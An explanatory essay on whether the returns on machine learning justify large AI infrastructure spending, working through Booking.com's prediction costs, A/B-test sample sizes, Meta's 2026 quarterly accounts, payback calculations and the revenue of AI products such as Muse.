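InfoQ (2026) reports that Booking.com had more than 480 models in 2024, which together made 400 billion predictions a day. If each model cost a hypothetical $1 million a year, a thousand predictions would cost about a third of a cent. At the same annual cost, a model that made only 10,000 predictions a day would cost 27 cents per prediction. That could still be worthwhile for deciding whether to approve a loan, but hardly for choosing which photograph to show.

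Smaller firms also find it harder to learn whether a model works. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised conversions by 337%. The test had only 157 visitors, with 12 conversions on the new page and 3 on the old one. They had never seen an improvement near that size in tens of thousands of tests at large companies. Reliably detecting a 10% improvement on such a site would take about 41,600 visitors per version. Detecting a 1% improvement, the kind that supports much of the value at Google and Netflix, would take about 4.2 million.

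A small firm can still look for large effects, which a test can detect with far fewer people. Azevedo and colleagues argue that when a few ideas produce most of the value, many small tests are better than a few big ones. A firm whose current method is poor has the best chance of finding a large effect, because its first model may replace guesswork.

A firm can also buy a model instead of building one, as shops do with Stripe's fraud detection. The seller then does much of the maintenance, and the buyer needs little data of its own. But the buyer still has to fit the product into its work, and its competitors can buy the same one. If every shop in a town cuts its costs by 2% with the same software, the shops will probably pass much of the saving on to their customers because they compete with each other.

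## Whether past returns justify AI spending in 2025 and 2026

Technology companies spent $404 billion on infrastructure in 2025. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites forecasts from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that they would spend $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Most of this is capital spending, or money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A company pays for these assets upfront but charges them against profit over several years. A $10 billion data centre with a ten-year life uses $10 billion of cash now but reduces profit by $1 billion in each of the ten years, so the full cost of a bad investment can take a long time to appear in profits.

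Supporters of the spending often point to older uses of machine learning. They argue that search, advertising and recommendations already make money and will make more with larger models, so the new hardware will pay for itself even if chatbots bring in less than expected.

### How Nvidia and Meta make the argument

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the fullest version of this argument in November 2025, on a call transcribed in FactSet's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). He said companies were moving ordinary computing to graphics processors because general-purpose chips were getting cheaper more slowly than before. They were also replacing older machine learning with generative AI in search ranking, recommendations, advertising and content moderation. He said these two changes would require hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending, which he called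 "fully cash flow funded". In his account, only a third change, the rise of AI agents that plan and carry out tasks, depended on new products.

His main example was GEM, Meta's large advertising model. Meta had reported that it raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Those gains support the claim that larger models can improve an existing use, but they don't establish that the improvement is large enough to pay for the hardware that companies are buying now. On the same call Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimated that the existing work of the largest cloud and internet companies would supply about half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity, so the other half would have to come from elsewhere.

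Nvidia has a financial interest in the argument. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. MarketBeat reports that five large customers supply a little over half of its data-centre revenue, so Nvidia would suffer badly if they lost faith in the spending. According to Fortune (2025), Huang noted that nearly all the companies he had named as leaders were Nvidia customers.

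Nvidia also invests in some of those customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If it put $10 billion into a start-up that then spent $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would record $10 billion of sales before anyone outside the two companies had paid for an AI product. Such sales are weak evidence of demand from end users, although Huang expects extraordinary returns on the investments.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a similar case as a buyer. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that Meta's advertising revenue was growing by more dollars than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off". That conclusion doesn't follow, because Meta was also showing more advertisements and benefiting from a stronger economy and favourable exchange rates. Zuckerberg sees results from Meta's internal tests that outsiders can't,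 but he also needs shareholders to tolerate the spending.

### Meta's accounts for the third quarter of 2026

Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose by 26% while its costs rose by 68%, which halved its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. AI spending does not account for the whole fall, because the costs included a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. The last column below excludes this charge.

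| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Without the charge, costs rose by 36% and operating income by 11%. The margin still fell, by about five percentage points instead of 20.

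Net income, by contrast, overstated Meta's growth. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reported that Meta's profit had more than tripled, but this was because a $15.93 billion tax charge had reduced profit a year earlier. Without that charge in 2025 and the legal agreement in 2026, net income would have risen by only about 2%.

Meta has faced repeated legal charges. It recorded another $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, and hours before it published these results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion over an older privacy scandal, which Meta plans to appeal. Excluding such costs makes sense when judging whether new hardware earns back its cost. But an estimate of what Meta's recommendation systems have earned in total might count the cost of the agreement about teenagers, since it concerned the effects of the apps those systems run.

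Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for its assets, fell from $10.6 billion in 2025 to −$2.1 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes. It fell mainly because capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Adding capital spending back to free cash flow gives operating cash of about $30 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in 2026, so operating cash grew slightly, but capital spending grew more and exceeded it in 2026. The legal agreement probably had a small effect, because Meta will make the payments over about a decade.

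A company can have negative free cash flow without making a loss. A baker who earns $50,000 and buys a $60,000 oven has negative free cash flow that year, but the oven may prove to be a good investment.

### What the hardware has to earn

One quarter of Meta's capital spending, $34.9 billion, is enough to show how a payback calculation works. If the equipment lasts n years and investors require a return of r a year, the extra profit it must earn each year is

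cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Profit here means extra income after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before any charge for the equipment. The lifetimes and the 8% return in the table are assumptions.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly profit to recover the cost | Yearly profit to recover the cost and earn 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 5 years | $7.0 billion | $8.7 billion |
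| 8 years | $4.4 billion | $6.1 billion |

The right lifetime is uncertain. Buildings can last for decades, and Kress said that chips Nvidia had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. But she said that its new chips did ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation on one popular model. A company with a limited supply of electricity may want to replace an old chip that still works, because a new one would do much more work with the same power.

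If the equipment lasts five years and must return 8%, the quarter's spending has to earn $8.7 billion a year, about 3.5% of Meta's advertising revenue at the latest rate. That looks achievable, since Meta has reported several gains of that size in conversions. But Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in all of 2026, and the midpoint of that range would require about $35 billion a year, or 14% of advertising revenue. If Meta spent that midpoint amount every year for five years, the equipment would eventually have to earn about $175 billion a year, or about 70% of current advertising revenue.

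This calculation may understate the return, because some of the money replaces old machines that keep Facebook and Instagram running. The return on the replacements is the revenue Meta would lose without them. But the calculation also overstates the return by leaving out AI costs that aren't capital spending, including researchers' salaries, rented cloud computing and fees for using other companies' models.

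### Average and marginal return

The average return on an investment is the total gain divided by the total cost. The marginal return is the gain from the last dollar spent. In this invented example, a company buys computing in blocks of $1 billion and uses each block for the best project it has left.

| Block | Gain from this block | Average gain per dollar so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.0 billion | $5.00 |
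| Second | $2.0 billion | $3.50 |
| Third | $1.1 billion | $2.70 |
| Fourth | $0.6 billion | $2.18 |

After the fourth block, the company can truthfully report that it has earned more than $2 for every dollar spent overall, even though it lost $400 million on that block. Similarly, the record of profitable models at Google, Meta and Netflix is evidence about the average return on past spending, but the decision to build another data centre depends on how much additional return it would bring.

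In February 2026 Huang told analysts that "compute is revenues" in the new economy, reasoning that cloud companies cannot grow much without the capacity to generate chatbots' output (Fortune, 2026). This is true of a company that turns customers away, but once it can serve all of them, further capacity goes unused and adds no revenue.

In July, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that the company had "numerous ROI positive places" for more computing, even in its core business. Her claim is relevant because it concerns the return on additional spending, but she gave no figure. Zuckerberg repeated the point in October, saying that Meta had not yet reached the limit of what computing could do for its existing business, according to a Chinese translation of the earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

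The few published figures are hard to interpret. Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, increased the number of sessions on Instagram by only 0.15%, so the company may have been near the limit of what better ranking could add. But in the following quarter another change increased the time people spent watching Reels on Instagram by more than 4%, which suggests there was still room to improve. Neither figure includes computing costs, and some of the extra viewing may have come from other parts of the app.

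Meta's accounts allow a cruder estimate. Its quarterly revenue grew by $13.4 billion in a year, and its costs, excluding the legal charge, grew by $11.0 billion. Meta therefore kept about 18 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit, compared with 40 cents of the average dollar a year earlier. The extra costs include research on products that have barely begun to earn anything, so the 18 cents is not the marginal return on advertising models. But it does show that a highly profitable company's new spending can be much less profitable than its existing business.

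Marginal returns do not have to fall, because a better model can make new kinds of product possible, and the best project available may be one that didn't exist a year ago. Competition also changes the baseline for measuring returns. If a rival's improved recommendations would take away 5% of Meta's users, spending that keeps those users has a return, even though it produces no growth. Both companies could end up paying for hardware and be no better off than before.

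### Advertising models and general-purpose models

Returns from older uses of machine learning can justify spending only on the hardware that serves those uses. Meta reported $63.1 billion in advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026, almost 98% of its total revenue. It made another $1.1 billion from other services in its apps, mainly paid messaging on WhatsApp and subscriptions, and $443 million from glasses and headsets.

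The accounts do not divide capital spending in the same way. When an analyst asked in July which new products would show a return first, Zuckerberg gave no percentages but said that "a substantial amount" of Meta's computing went to training models that could compete with those of the leading laboratories. He said the rest was spread across the core business, new consumer products, and tools and computing for other companies.

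Training GEM probably accounts for little of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, since the rough estimate of $130 million a year for 5,000 chips is about a thousandth of that total. Running advertising and recommendation models for billions of people could cost many times more, so the core business may still take a large share. But the best-documented gains came from a model that was cheap to train compared with what Meta is now building.

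Suppose that 30% of the $140 billion is for advertising and recommendations and 70% is for everything else. With a five-year life and an 8% return, the advertising and recommendations spending must earn $10.5 billion a year, or about 4% of current advertising revenue, which seems plausible. The rest must earn $24.5 billion a year. Meta's other revenue is $1.1 billion a quarter. Even if all of it came from AI products and cost nothing to earn, it would supply less than a fifth of the required $24.5 billion.

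Any such division is partly arbitrary because the same model can do both jobs. Meta uses its general-purpose models to work out what posts are about, and has begun testing whether its newest one, Muse Wonder, can improve the recommendation and advertising systems on its own. If that works, part of Muse Wonder's cost should be assigned to the advertising business.

The problem is larger for the industry as a whole, which on the same assumptions must earn about $198 billion a year from $790 billion of spending. That is roughly a third of the combined advertising revenue of Google and Meta, and it covers only the equipment bought in 2026. Better advertisements alone are very unlikely to bring in that much. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computing to customers, who will pay for much of the hardware, but those customers need a profitable use for it.

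### What products sold as AI add

When people buy a product because it is AI, such as a chatbot subscription, no one has to estimate how much of the revenue comes from the model, as they do with Instagram advertising. The customer has also decided that the product is worth its price, which is firmer evidence of value than an extra minute of viewing.

On Nvidia's earnings call in November 2025, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, cited the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and a million business customers, and described its gross margins as healthy. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $7 billion in October 2025, up from $1 billion at the start of the year. Annualised revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $7 billion would be about $580 million in a month.

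These figures are more than a year old, a long time for companies growing so fast. They are good evidence that customers wanted the products, but they leave out some of the largest costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If a company has $10 billion in revenue, spends $4 billion running its models for customers, and spends another $9 billion training new models and paying its staff, it has a healthy gross margin of 60% but loses $3 billion.

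Whether such a company becomes profitable depends largely on whether the $9 billion it spends on training and staff grows with revenue. If revenue triples and this spending stays the same, the company makes a profit of $9 billion. If competitors force it to triple this spending too, it loses $9 billion. Zuckerberg calls training a large fixed cost and argues that a company with a leading model should therefore sell as much high-margin use of it as possible. That is sensible as long as the model stays good enough to sell, but the company has to pay for training again with each new model, so the cost is fixed only for a short time.

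Meta's own test case is Muse, a personal agent released in the United States and Canada in the late summer of 2026. More than 10 million people set it up in roughly the first six weeks, and about a quarter of them use it on a typical day. Shopping is the most common use, and the average order is above $200. Meta plans to earn commissions from merchants and sell subscriptions, but has not published any revenue figures for Muse.

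If a quarter of those 10 million people placed one $200 order a month and Meta kept 5%, it would earn $300 million a year. To supply the $24.5 billion in the earlier example, Muse would need about 80 times as much revenue, or some 800 million people with the same habits. That is conceivable, since Meta already has 3.6 billion daily users across its apps. But Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse now needs a great deal of computing. He expects its efficiency to improve at least tenfold within a year and says that it could be highly profitable within several years. Until then, cash from the core business will pay for its expansion.

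Old uses of machine learning are therefore financing the new ones. This makes a sudden collapse of funding less likely than in the 1980s, but it is not evidence that the new products will earn a return. Amazon's core business was also profitable while the company lost billions of dollars on its devices.

### The investors' case

Investors who favour the spending can point to a shortage of computing capacity. Zuckerberg said in July that other companies had offered to buy Meta's capacity for significantly more than it had paid. If so, Meta could recover its money even if its own products failed. This is a good argument while the shortage lasts, but if several companies find at the same time that they have built too much, they will all try to sell, and prices could quickly fall below what they paid.

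Meta can also still adjust some of its later spending. Li explained that for 2028 and beyond it was securing land, power and buildings and would decide later how many chips to buy. This lets Meta postpone buying the chips, which lose value faster than the other parts of a data centre.

Sceptical investors worry about how the companies are paying for AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the largest spenders were already using more than their free cash flow and borrowing the difference. The rating agency Moody's, cited in another Fortune article (2026), counted $662 billion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun and did not appear on the companies' balance sheets. A company can stop buying chips within months, but it has to keep paying rent and interest. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's cash and securities fell from $90.3 billion to $82.4 billion, slightly less than its debt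 of $83.7 billion.

Growth in AI spending cannot continue for long. Fortune calculated that if the five largest spenders doubled their budgets every year, they would spend $5.6 trillion in 2029. The eventual slowdown will hurt suppliers such as Nvidia even if every data centre built by then is profitable.

Share prices don't show conclusively whether past returns justify AI spending. In October 2025, Meta's shares plunged after Zuckerberg announced higher spending and said he wanted to avoid "underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). After the October 2026 results, the shares rose by 3% to 5% in evening trading, then fell by 5.4% the next day, although the accounts had not changed.

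Nvidia's shares also fell in the autumn of 2026, partly for reasons unrelated to the returns on AI. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a week-long slide in November after Huang resigned over a personal scandal. The shares rose by more than 4% when Nvidia, with Kress as interim chief executive, announced that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Kress also raised the growth forecast for the financial year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. These results are strong evidence that companies will keep buying the hardware, but Nvidia's revenue is capital spending that its customers still have to earn back.
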